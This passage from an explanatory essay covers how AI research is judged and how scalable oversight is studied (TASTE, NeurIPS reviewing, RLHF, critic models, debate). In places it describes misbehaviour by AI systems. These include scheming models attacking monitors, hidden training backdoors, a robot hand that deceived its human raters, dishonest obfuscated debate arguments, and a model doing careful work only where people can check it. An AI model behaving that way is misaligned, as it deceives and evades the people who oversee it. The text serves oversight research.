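| LiTransProQA | 0.920 | 0.996 | higher |
| COMETKiwi | 0.722 | 0.760 | higher |
| MetricX-QE | 8.66 | 8.35 | lower |

Correlations with the readers' choices were weak or negative. LiTransProQA, in which a language model answers questions about a translation's literary quality, was not a fair test here because the machine translations had already gone through rounds of review with a modified version of the same questions. A nearly perfect score is therefore not surprising, but the earlier review does not explain the other two results.

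Unlike the readers, the measures take the original text into account. A literary translator may depart from the original's wording to keep a joke or a rhythm, and a measure that rewards closeness to that wording would give this a lower score. So the machine's versions could in principle be more faithful, in a narrow sense, and still be less pleasant to read. Anyone who used these measures to choose a translation for the readers in this study would usually have chosen the one they liked less.

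The gap was wider in a small trial with other target languages. Five native speakers compared translations of two books into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, and preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passage judgements. Four of the five correctly identified the machine translation. The Polish machine version, for example, had the equivalent of "posthumous press articles" where the translator used the ordinary word for an obituary. Because there were so few readers, some of them researchers or volunteers, the trial is only a reason to be careful about extending the English results to other languages.

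Newer models may do better, and Zamaraeva and colleagues tested some of them on unusually demanding lines, fans' favourite quotations from five Soviet comedies. An overall score for a film combines its few memorable lines with thousands of forgettable ones, so they used only the 71 lines that fans had named in online polls. For each line, a person checked a short explanation of what makes it work and approved a reference translation. Judges then assessed how each system had translated the line.

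Without the explanations, the models often translated the words but lost the joke. With them, GPT-6 Sol came close to the approved references on most of the films, according to human judges. An automatic version of the line-by-line method tracked the human verdicts. Measures that used no reference did not track them, even when the researchers applied them only to the chosen lines, and neither did an AI judge that read the whole film.

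The explanations work rather like a rubric for a single line, and they allow translations that share almost no words with the reference. But someone has to know which lines need an explanation. Fans of these comedies have had decades to decide, whereas the editor of a new novel would have to choose the important passages before it had any readers.

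## What agreement, consistency and later results show about a judgement

Someone who funds research has to choose between proposals before anyone has done the work, with no answer key to check her choices against. She can ask other experts whether they agree with her, check whether her own verdicts are consistent, or wait to see how the research turns out. Researchers have recently tried all three checks on the judging of AI research, and a model that looks like a good judge on one can look like a poor one on another.

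### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. They first had to find out what the researchers preferred, which was difficult.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question is how to anticipate attacks by a scheming model (one that secretly works against the people supervising it) when nobody has designed tests for those attacks. One proposal for this question is to measure whether such a model gets better at attacking a monitoring system after reading transcripts of its own earlier sessions with that system.

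Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals, working alone at first. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea a full-time safety researcher might propose). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

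Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the first pair's conversation. Two people who have just talked may agree only because one of them gave in.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
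| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the researchers' first preferences agreed at close to the rate expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement across all their preferences fell slightly. It rose only among the judgements made with strong confidence, so discussion without the confidence filter did not help.

Perhaps the discussions taught people when to be confident. A researcher who learns that she misread a proposal can correct her score, and one whose partner raises a doubt she can't answer can stop rating her confidence as strong. Averaging the partners' first scores did not have the same effect (agreement was 57 percent), so the gain probably didn't come only from random errors cancelling out.

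But the 68 percent comes from only 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points either way, which includes the 59 percent from before the discussions. One researcher accounts for 30 of the 58. That person's agreement with others was 59 percent across all first judgements and 62 percent for the strong-confidence ones after discussion. Six other researchers improved by more, but each had only two to eight comparisons.

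Recordings of the discussions show more clearly what the researchers disagreed about. A model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In about a third, one person had misread the proposal or did not know of earlier work, or both found the text confusing. Talking can fix all of these. In 23 percent, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Talking probably won't settle those disagreements, though an experiment might.

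In another 21 percent, they gave different weights to importance, originality and ease. One researcher liked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, leave traces. She thought it was a simple and necessary first step. Her partner found it unoriginal. They explained their reasons to each other but kept their rankings. More discussion might not have changed anything, because they disagreed about what makes a proposal good.

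### Whether filtering removes noise or difficulty

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. Each pair has a label marking the better proposal, based on the judgement of one researcher who was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with the labels 77 percent of the time, on the 85 pairs where Baig and colleagues could compare the two.

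That figure is an estimate. Often nobody else had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each one from someone who had not discussed it with the labeller. The more usual method requires a second person who scored both. Baig and colleagues report that this method gives 83 percent agreement, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and without them agreement drops to about 70 percent.

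The filters used one researcher's confidence and scores, and took no account of whether anyone else agreed. The test kept the 16 of 85 pairs on which most of the other researchers' scores favoured the proposal that the labeller had ranked lower. The 77 percent agreement therefore did not come from discarding the pairs that people disagreed about, and it shows that when one researcher is sure of a large difference, others usually see it too.

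The filters remove most of the difficult cases. After discussion, Baig and colleagues had 285 comparisons between researchers on proposals for the same question, excluding ties, and only 18 pass both filters. Most of the remaining comparisons are between a weak proposal and a decent one, since the labeller gave only 8 of the 50 proposals in the test a score of 4 or 5. A funder with ten decent proposals and enough money for three has to make the close comparisons that the filters discard, and she should not expect her experts to agree on 77 percent of those.

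Some of the discarded disagreements were noise, such as those caused by misreading. But if two researchers differ over how much originality should count, perhaps neither is wrong, as with the two translators of *Elle n'a jamais su dire non*. A test without such pairs measures the part of research taste that people share. That is worth measuring, but a researcher with unusual and excellent taste could do badly on it. The ten researchers could also share a mistake, as the physicists who believed in the aether did.

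### How models scored against the researchers

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the label in 60 percent of pairs, followed by Kimi K3 with 59 percent and Grok 4.5 with 58. Opus 5 scored 51 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 48 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41. With so few pairs, a model that guessed could easily score anywhere between about 40 and 60 percent, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, by a very narrow margin.

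If a model scored too far below half for bad luck to explain, its judgements would depend on something that matters to the researchers, but in the opposite direction.

Baig and colleagues found signs of a milder difference in values. They asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more novel and easier to complete. The models' novelty ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models preferred the proposals they rated as more important, and those ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). So these models could often identify a quality that the researchers seemed to value, but gave it less weight.

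The models also rewarded proposals for answering the question, although the rubric told them to ignore this. In 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and hiding the question raised the five models' accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points. Ignoring the instruction was plainly a mistake, but giving less weight to novelty may not have been, because the test's only standard is the preferences of ten researchers from two AI safety organisations. Those researchers had also discussed the proposals with a partner, which the models did not do.

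### Two committees reviewing the same papers

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has tested how often judges agree when they can't skip the hard cases. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 submissions, about a tenth of the total, to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23 percent.

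Agreement of about 75 percent means less here than the 77 percent in TASTE because the conference rejects most papers. If each committee had accepted 23 percent of papers at random, they would still have agreed about 65 percent of the time (0.23² + 0.77²). Agreement was lower on accepted papers, since each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

These reviewers had advantages over the researchers in TASTE. They read finished papers, with results, and several people reviewed each one. But the conference has to decide about every submission, even when its reviewers are unsure. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the agreement in TASTE comes from choosing which judgements to count.

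### Whether a judge's answers fit together

Unlike agreement, consistency can be checked with only one judge, by comparing that judge's answers with each other. Hodgson did this by giving wine judges the same wine three times. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) applies a more demanding version to AI models, using different questions whose answers constrain one another.

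Part of their index, called ACCoRD, might involve asking a model for the probability of a claim A, and another copy of the model for the probability that A and B are both true. The second number can't be higher than the first. Suppose a model gives a 40 percent chance that governments will sign a treaty on AI by 2030, and a 55 percent chance that they will sign one that includes inspections. Every treaty with inspections is a treaty, so you can tell that at least one of the numbers is wrong without knowing anything about diplomacy. The index uses 567 of these constraints, all checked by people, and some concern preferences instead of probabilities.

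The answers in a set can't all be right unless they are coherent with each other. Cooper and colleagues say that if a model is inconsistent on some set of questions, people should not by default trust its reasoning on them. They do not claim that a consistent model deserves trust, nor does their argument imply it. Answers of 40 and 30 percent about the treaty are coherent, but so are answers of 90 and 80 percent, or 5 and 1 percent.

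Adding more constraints does not solve this. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 100 percent to everything that is true in an imaginary world and 0 to everything that is false there. Her answers satisfy all the laws of probability, but she could be wrong about the treaty, the inspections and almost anything else. An incoherent judge may still be right about the one question that matters, and either of the model's original numbers for the treaty could be correct.

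Coherence makes up only 20 percent of the index. Another 60 percent comes from LMCA, a set of arguments on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI. It contains 560 short texts that each take a position, and 1,461 arguments against them. Models rate how good the arguments are, which they can do without knowing which positions are true. For example, someone who doesn't know whether fish feel pain can still see that "they don't scream" is a weak argument that fish feel no pain.

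LMCA still needs a human standard. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, and a model does well by giving similar ratings. Other people rated some of the same arguments, and they agreed with one another much more than models agreed with people. In one check, four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. So this part of the index is another test of agreement, though on a question that may be easier to agree about. It also doesn't show whether an argument's conclusion is true, since a bad argument can support a true claim.

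The last 20 percent comes from 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, of which Fable 5 answered 98 percent correctly. Human ratings of arguments are noisy, so Cooper and colleagues expect even an excellent judge to score only about 85 out of 100 on LMCA. That puts the highest realistic score on the whole index at about 91:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Opus 5 had the best score in August 2026, at 73.6, but performed at chance on TASTE. Weighing an argument and spotting a promising project may be different skills. One person's careful ratings may also be easier to predict than the tastes of ten researchers who disagree with one another.

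### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Unlike agreement and coherence, later results seem to provide evidence that doesn't come from the judges themselves. They are also the feedback that Kahneman and Klein think an expert needs before anyone should trust her intuition. But someone has to decide which results count and what they are evidence for.

In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked experts in language processing to review research ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas assigned at random. Each spent more than 100 hours on a project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for people's, and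 the model's early advantage disappeared.

The first reviewers had apparently overlooked weaknesses that appeared only when someone tried the ideas. For example, a plan might depend on a measurement that turns out to be impossible. The second scores are better informed, but they are still opinions, and they apply to a whole project, whose quality also depends on who did the work. Assigning ideas at random should even out these differences between researchers across the two groups, but a single good idea could still have gone to the wrong researcher.

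A good idea can still fail. Suppose a proposal would take four months and has a one in five chance of leading to an important discovery. A laboratory could be right to fund it, even though it will probably fail. A judge who approves ten such proposals should expect about eight to fail. One result is therefore weak evidence of whether her judgement was sound when she made it, and a fair test needs many results.

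Citations are a later result that is easier to collect. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, went back to its papers seven years later. They found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among accepted papers, but did find one among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not strong ones, a little like the wine judges, who were more consistent about wines they disliked. However, citations depend on fashion and the authors' fame as well as on quality, so a reviewer who failed to predict them may still have been right about a paper.

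### Matching what a field went on to publish

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a whole field's later work as the standard. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. Then they measured how many of the ideas in papers from 2026 also appeared in the proposals. A model compared each paper with the most similar proposals on five points, including the problem, motivation and approach, with more weight on points that papers rarely share.

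On average, the agents reached 18 percent of the human level. The human level is itself low, since the 2026 papers covered only 10.5 to 13.9 percent of one another's ideas by the same measure. The agents found the problems people were working on much more often than the methods people used.

Published papers show what researchers chose to work on, which may not be what was most worth doing. Counting matches with those papers therefore favours proposals that follow a fashion over better ideas that nobody else had. For instance, one 2026 paper and one of the proposals both aim to help a model that predicts its surroundings adapt when those surroundings change. The paper's method adjusts a small set of added weights, whereas the proposal's method stores past observations and consults them. The proposal is recorded as missing the paper's approach, whether or not its own method would have worked.

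To address this possibility, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 documents from 0 to 100. Half were AI proposals and half were 2026 papers, and the reviewers were not told which were which.

| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 49 | 75 | 71 |
| AI proposals with a matching paper | 39 | 66 | 54 |
| AI proposals without one | 38 | 61 | 47 |

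They conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. The table gives only modest support for this. The two groups have almost the same overall rating and differ mainly in how likely the reviewers thought they were to succeed. That is a prediction, and a reviewer who follows the field may have more faith in an idea that resembles something already published. The reviewers also correctly labelled 86 percent of the AI proposals as AI-generated, which could have lowered the scores of both groups.

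The results for individual models are a stronger reason to doubt that matching measures taste. Llama 4 Scout, a model from April 2025, matched more human ideas than the other five models tested, but the reviewers gave it the lowest overall rating, 22.5. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the highest, 46.9, though it matched far fewer human ideas.

### Judging experiments by their measured results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses measurements instead of opinions. It sets eight problems in AI development, in areas such as choosing training data or training a small language model, and a program scores each solution on data the researcher has not seen. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same second model always writes the code, to keep programming skill out of the comparison. Twenty-four human experts did the same job under the same limits, including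 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip, and the best human attempt at each problem became the baseline.

The main measure is how little computing a researcher needs to reach a certain score. If the expert takes 40 hours and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

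Opus 5, which was at chance on TASTE, had a multiplier of 1.12 on four of these problems, about level with the best experts. These results are compatible because TASTE measures how well a model picks the project researchers would rather see, while TasteVal measures how well it picks experiments that raise a score quickly once someone else has chosen the project. None of the 540 sampled TasteVal solutions from 18 models contained a component that was new to the literature, and none of the human experts' solutions did either.

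Even a measured result needs interpretation. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake chance variation for a real improvement.

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but acknowledge that their test leaves out the choice of problem. They also made the problems "deliberately easy to verify". To see how much this mattered, they hid the scoring method on four problems, so models had to build their own measure of progress, as researchers usually do. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the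 experts in the baseline had been able to see their scores. But both drops are in the direction one would expect if deciding what to measure is part of a researcher's skill.

Choosing a problem may also be what models do worst. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

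Carrying out both proposals in some of the TASTE pairs where a model and the researchers disagree would be a direct way to find out who chose better. Each proposal is for a project that takes two people four months, so ten pairs would need 160 person-months of work (20 projects × 2 people × 4 months). Experts would then have to judge what the projects had achieved, and might disagree about that too. If a proposal depends on how future AI systems will behave, even completing the project might not show whether it was the better choice.

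## Scalable oversight: helping a judge who cannot check the work alone

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without ever defining a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train machines on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write a formula that rewards it. Their method repeats four steps:

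1. The robot moves, at first at random, and the program picks out pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person chooses the clip that looks more like a backflip, or says that the two are equally good or impossible to compare.
3. A separate program, the reward model, learns to score the robot's movements so that the clips' total scores predict the person's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula.
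4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring movements more likely, and the person compares clips of the new behaviour.

The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, and practised for about 70 simulated hours. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a scoring formula by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant backflip. But the researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the robot learned their idea of a good backflip.

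They also tried the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the program. On eight tasks with simulated robots, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the real score. The method did less well on some Atari video games. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing to judge.

It mattered that people kept comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The early clips came from a player that could barely hit the ball, so they contained no endless rallies for people to reject. Those early comparisons had the same weakness as a rubric written before seeing any outputs.

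OpenAI later used comparisons to train language models. About 50,000 comparisons were enough for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and people liked its answers as much as those of an ordinary model over 100 times larger.

Comparisons work for backflips because the target is hard to state but easy to see. OpenAI also describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be holding the object, and the people watching approved. More comparisons from the same camera would have rewarded the trick more reliably. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They could do so only because they had found out that the hand was empty.

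*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people supervise AI work they could not check well alone. Most of these methods give the judge a second AI system, which is meant to make flaws in the work easier to see.

### Whether evaluating is easier than generating

These methods depend on the claim that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, which Jan Leike defends in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. If the claim is true, a person with some help could supervise a system that does the work better than they can.

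The most formal support for the idea that checking work is often easier than doing it comes from computer science, where most researchers believe that some problems are very hard to solve even though anyone can check a solution quickly. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid takes much longer than checking it. Leike adds that football fans can tell who is playing well, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and employers assess their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. A paper for the NeurIPS conference takes at least 1,000 hours to write, and four reviews of it take perhaps 12 hours in total, yet two committees agreed on 77 percent of decisions.

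This evidence is weaker than it looks. The class of problems called NP is defined as those whose solutions are quick to check, so it is not evidence that checking is easy elsewhere. Sports are a similarly biased sample because, as Leike acknowledges, nobody would watch a sport if the audience couldn't tell who was winning. And the NeurIPS committees would have agreed on most papers by chance, which makes their 77 percent agreement less impressive.

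Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't detect contamination without laboratory equipment, and sellers flood the market with poor products.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks that most goods are more like the supplements. Wentworth expects that research into a household item such as a keyboard, carpet or refrigerator would usually reveal a fault that makes life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have no reason to fix such faults because buyers don't know what to look for. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate AI safety research to AI, because they don't understand what they want well enough to know what to check.

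This impression doesn't come from a survey, and one reader of the post replied that research into popular products mostly turned up clever features. A defender of Leike can also accept every hidden fault in the refrigerator, because the claim is only that evaluating is easier than generating. Someone who picks a mediocre refrigerator is still much better off than someone who tries to build one. But this defence works only if the faults that buyers miss are tolerable, like noise in a refrigerator that still keeps the milk cold. A single unnoticed gap in a safety argument may make it worthless.

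Leike also argues that if safety research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people would be in trouble even without AI, because a researcher who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. But he reports in the same essay that researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress, so parts of the field may already be in that position.

A judge can make checking easier by refusing work that is hard to check. For instance, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A manager can avoid this problem by sending back any program that doesn't obviously stop. The manager will reject some good programs, and may still accept one whose author has hidden a trick in it. Leike acknowledges that deliberately misleading work may be much harder to evaluate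 than honest work. For example, someone can plant a hidden fault in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the training code.

Confirming that no flaws remain is also harder than confirming a flaw. Suppose an editor who doesn't read French has an AI assistant check a translated novel. When the assistant reports that the translator wrote "library" for *librairie*, she can look the word up and see that it means "bookshop". She can do the same for the next 17 errors it finds. But if the assistant then reports that there are no more, she can't check that by looking up a word.

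She can still estimate how much the assistant misses. Suppose a translator adds 50 errors to a copy of the book, and the assistant finds 45 of them, or 90 percent. If the 18 real errors it found are also 90 percent of the total, there were 20, and two remain. This estimate is reliable only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the translator planted misspellings and the real errors are missed jokes, she will greatly underestimate how many remain.

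### Critiques written by models

Researchers have used planted flaws to test whether a model's criticisms help people judge. In an experiment in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people criticised summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom but didn't mention that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

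Some of the summaries came from a model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw and recorded it. The evaluators listed as many faults as they could. Half worked alone, and the others saw up to eight criticisms from a model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

| | Without help | With a model's criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which people found a fault | 54% | 78% |
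| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The last row is reassuring, because a list of suggestions could have led evaluators to accept bad ones. The people who wrote the misleading summaries decided which criticisms were valid, and they accepted about the same share from evaluators with help as from those without it. But evaluators with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

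The study also gives a reason not to assume an output is sound because a model reports no flaw. Saunders and colleagues trained the same models to classify a summary as flawed or not and to describe a flaw. As the models grew, their descriptions showed no clear sign of catching up with their classifications. A model may therefore be able to detect that something is wrong without telling the judge what it is. Leike found this gap surprisingly small but worried that it did not shrink.

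McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code. Paid programmers added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers used such examples to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code.

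In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". It checked only that the file's location began with "/safedir", so files in "/safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT identified this flaw but exaggerated some smaller issues in the same program.

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own rather than planted, other programmers preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the human ones 63 percent of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more trivial faults and more nonexistent bugs. When people edited its reviews, the reviews still reported about as many real problems but fewer false ones.

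Finding more flaws did not always lead to better verdicts. In another test, programmers saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from a model did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect the comparison was lopsided, because each pair of solutions took many attempts to produce and each critique took only one.

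They also tried the critic on ordinary ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and 24 percent of the time decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating only 6 percent of the time.

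These answers had no key to check them against, so the result is more relevant to fuzzy tasks but harder to interpret. The 24 percent covers only answers in which the critic had found a problem, and those answers were probably worse than average. The critic may also have persuaded some reviewers to give a lower rating than the answer deserved. The programmers often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and agreed much more when they had a description of a planted bug to refer to. Without such a description, judging a critique can be about as fuzzy as judging the original work.

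*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) examines how good a critic has to be. A weaker model criticises a stronger one, which then revises its answer. On problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the weaker model was right 40 percent of the time on a first attempt and the stronger one 72 percent, yet the critiques still improved the stronger model's results. This is encouraging for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. But AIME answers are whole numbers, so it is always clear whether a revision is an improvement. The critiques are also used by the stronger model rather than by a person, so the experiment does not test whether a person could tell a good critique from a bad one.

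### Debate between two models

A single critic can mislead a judge, and adding a second one that argues the opposite case might prevent this. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

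Suppose a councillor has to decide whether a 400-page engineering report is right that a bridge is safe. One system says the report is right. A second objects that the calculation on page 212 assumes a stronger steel than the builders used. The first replies that the table on page 40 lists the stronger steel. The councillor can now settle this objection by reading one line of that table.

Irving and colleagues use complexity classes to explain how much debate could help a judge. A judge with limited time who hears from only one side can settle only questions in NP, where that side can show them a solution to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. It includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. A single game doesn't usually prove this,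 because the second player might have played better. But if both players are perfect, the judge can find the answer by watching one game.

In the first experiment, a program judged images of handwritten digits. It could see only six pixels of each image, and two AI systems competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Their competition raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent when it could see only four pixels. The systems could reveal only real pixels, but a debater using words can say something false.

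Later experiments used words, often in multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of human-written arguments did not help judges answer correctly. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue instead, and McAleese and colleagues report that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, even though better persuaders might be expected to deceive judges more often. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges and found that debate helped most reliably when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see.

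In these story questions, the judge mainly lacks information, and a well-chosen quotation can supply it. Debate may help less when the judge lacks skill. Turning to page 40 doesn't help the councillor if he or she can't understand the numbers there. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a review from Google DeepMind, cites a 2024 study by Rein in which models debated about code in front of people who had never programmed, with mostly negative results. The review also mentions an older suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. Replacing human judges with weak models makes experiments cheaper, but the review warns that such models may be too poor at following arguments, and that the gap between a weak and a strong model may not resemble the gap between people and superhuman AI.

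Recent theory gives more reason for optimism about the judge's workload. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines a question's "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits of the debate that a judge must inspect to get the right answer. For every problem in a class closely related to PSPACE, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, so doubling the length adds at most a fixed number of bits. But the proof covers only questions with a correct yes or no answer, and it assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge applies the rules without error.

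Real debaters may not be able to find each other's mistakes. Suppose a dishonest system defends a false conclusion with a 500-step argument containing one error, and the honest system can tell that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. The honest system then can't point the judge to the error. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. One research task still listed in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, is to build a set of questions on which this dishonest strategy would work.

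It is less clear how debate can help when people have not agreed on the target. The *TASTE* researchers disagreed about how much originality should count, and discussion did not resolve it. Two perfect debaters could have argued both sides better and still left the judge to decide what makes a proposal good.

### Breaking a task into parts

A judge who can't check a whole piece of work may be able to check it in parts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates debate to "factored cognition", in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. For example, to check a summary of a 300-page novel, a publisher could give each of 30 readers ten pages and the summary sentences that describe those pages, so no one would have to read the whole book.

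However, small errors would accumulate. If each reader is right 98 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.98^30, or about 55 percent. The publisher could use two readers for each part, but that would double the work and would not remove mistakes that both tend to make.

Some claims also can't be checked from any single part. A reader with ten pages can check that Anna leaves her husband in chapter four, but not that the novel is about regret or that the summary gets its tone right. Adding up the verdicts on each part can therefore give the wrong overall verdict, as Sadler found with scores for separate criteria. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes a related difficulty in deciding which simple problems to train AI helpers on before using them on harder ones.

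*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) describes a version of scalable oversight that sorts tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks without help, level-two tasks with an assistant that they trained on level one, and so on. For example, a person may be unable to find the bugs in a large program but able to confirm each bug that an assistant reports. If confirming a bug requires a complicated test, a second assistant can check the test.

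It is hard to know which level a task is on. If a judge treats a level-four task as level three, the assistant may not be good enough to reveal the flaws, and the judge will get no warning. Leike adds that a model might be better than people at telling the levels apart, and could then do careful work on tasks people can check and act without constraint on the rest.

Wentworth objects to this whole family of methods. In the extreme version, a person hands parts of a question to a few AI systems, which hand smaller parts to others, until each piece is trivial. Wentworth sees this as an enormous bureaucracy in which every handover can go wrong without anyone noticing. His example of an ordinary failure is a product built by 100 people, each responsible for one part. The product fails, and none of them can tell, even afterwards, whether their own part was to blame.

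Leike hopes that machines will eventually do all the thinking that goes into an evaluation, so that people only have to express their preferences. This would suit the owner who asks a lawyer for a contract. A system could explain that a clause lets the supplier raise the price every year, and the owner could decide whether that is acceptable. But a person or a machine has to pick out the clauses the owner would care about, because the owner can't object to an annual increase without hearing about it.

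### Testing the methods without an answer key

Testing whether an aid works requires knowing whether the judge who used it was right. Leike wants test tasks to be realistic, to be too hard for people to judge unaided, and to have a known answer. But real tasks that people can't judge usually have no known answer.

One solution, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is called *sandwiching* because it uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts do a task with the model's help but without seeing the experts' answers. If their answers match the experts', the method of helping them has worked.

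Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2022. They used exam questions from many subjects and questions about long texts, with the published answers in place of experts. According to McAleese and colleagues, people working with a model were more accurate than either alone. This result is useful because the people could have simply adopted the model's mistakes. But as Leike points out, sandwiching is limited to tasks that have trustworthy experts. It can't show what would happen on tasks the experts would also get wrong.

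Leike recommends planting flaws because it avoids the need for experts. Researchers take a real answer, make a copy with a flaw in it, and show each evaluator only one of the two, with or without help. The researchers know which version is worse because they added the flaw. A member of Leike's audience objected that evaluators might notice that someone had tampered with the text. Leike agreed that this could be a problem, and added that an AI assistant might recognise the sort of flaw that AI systems produce on request. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues planted were indeed more serious and harder to find than ChatGPT's natural mistakes.

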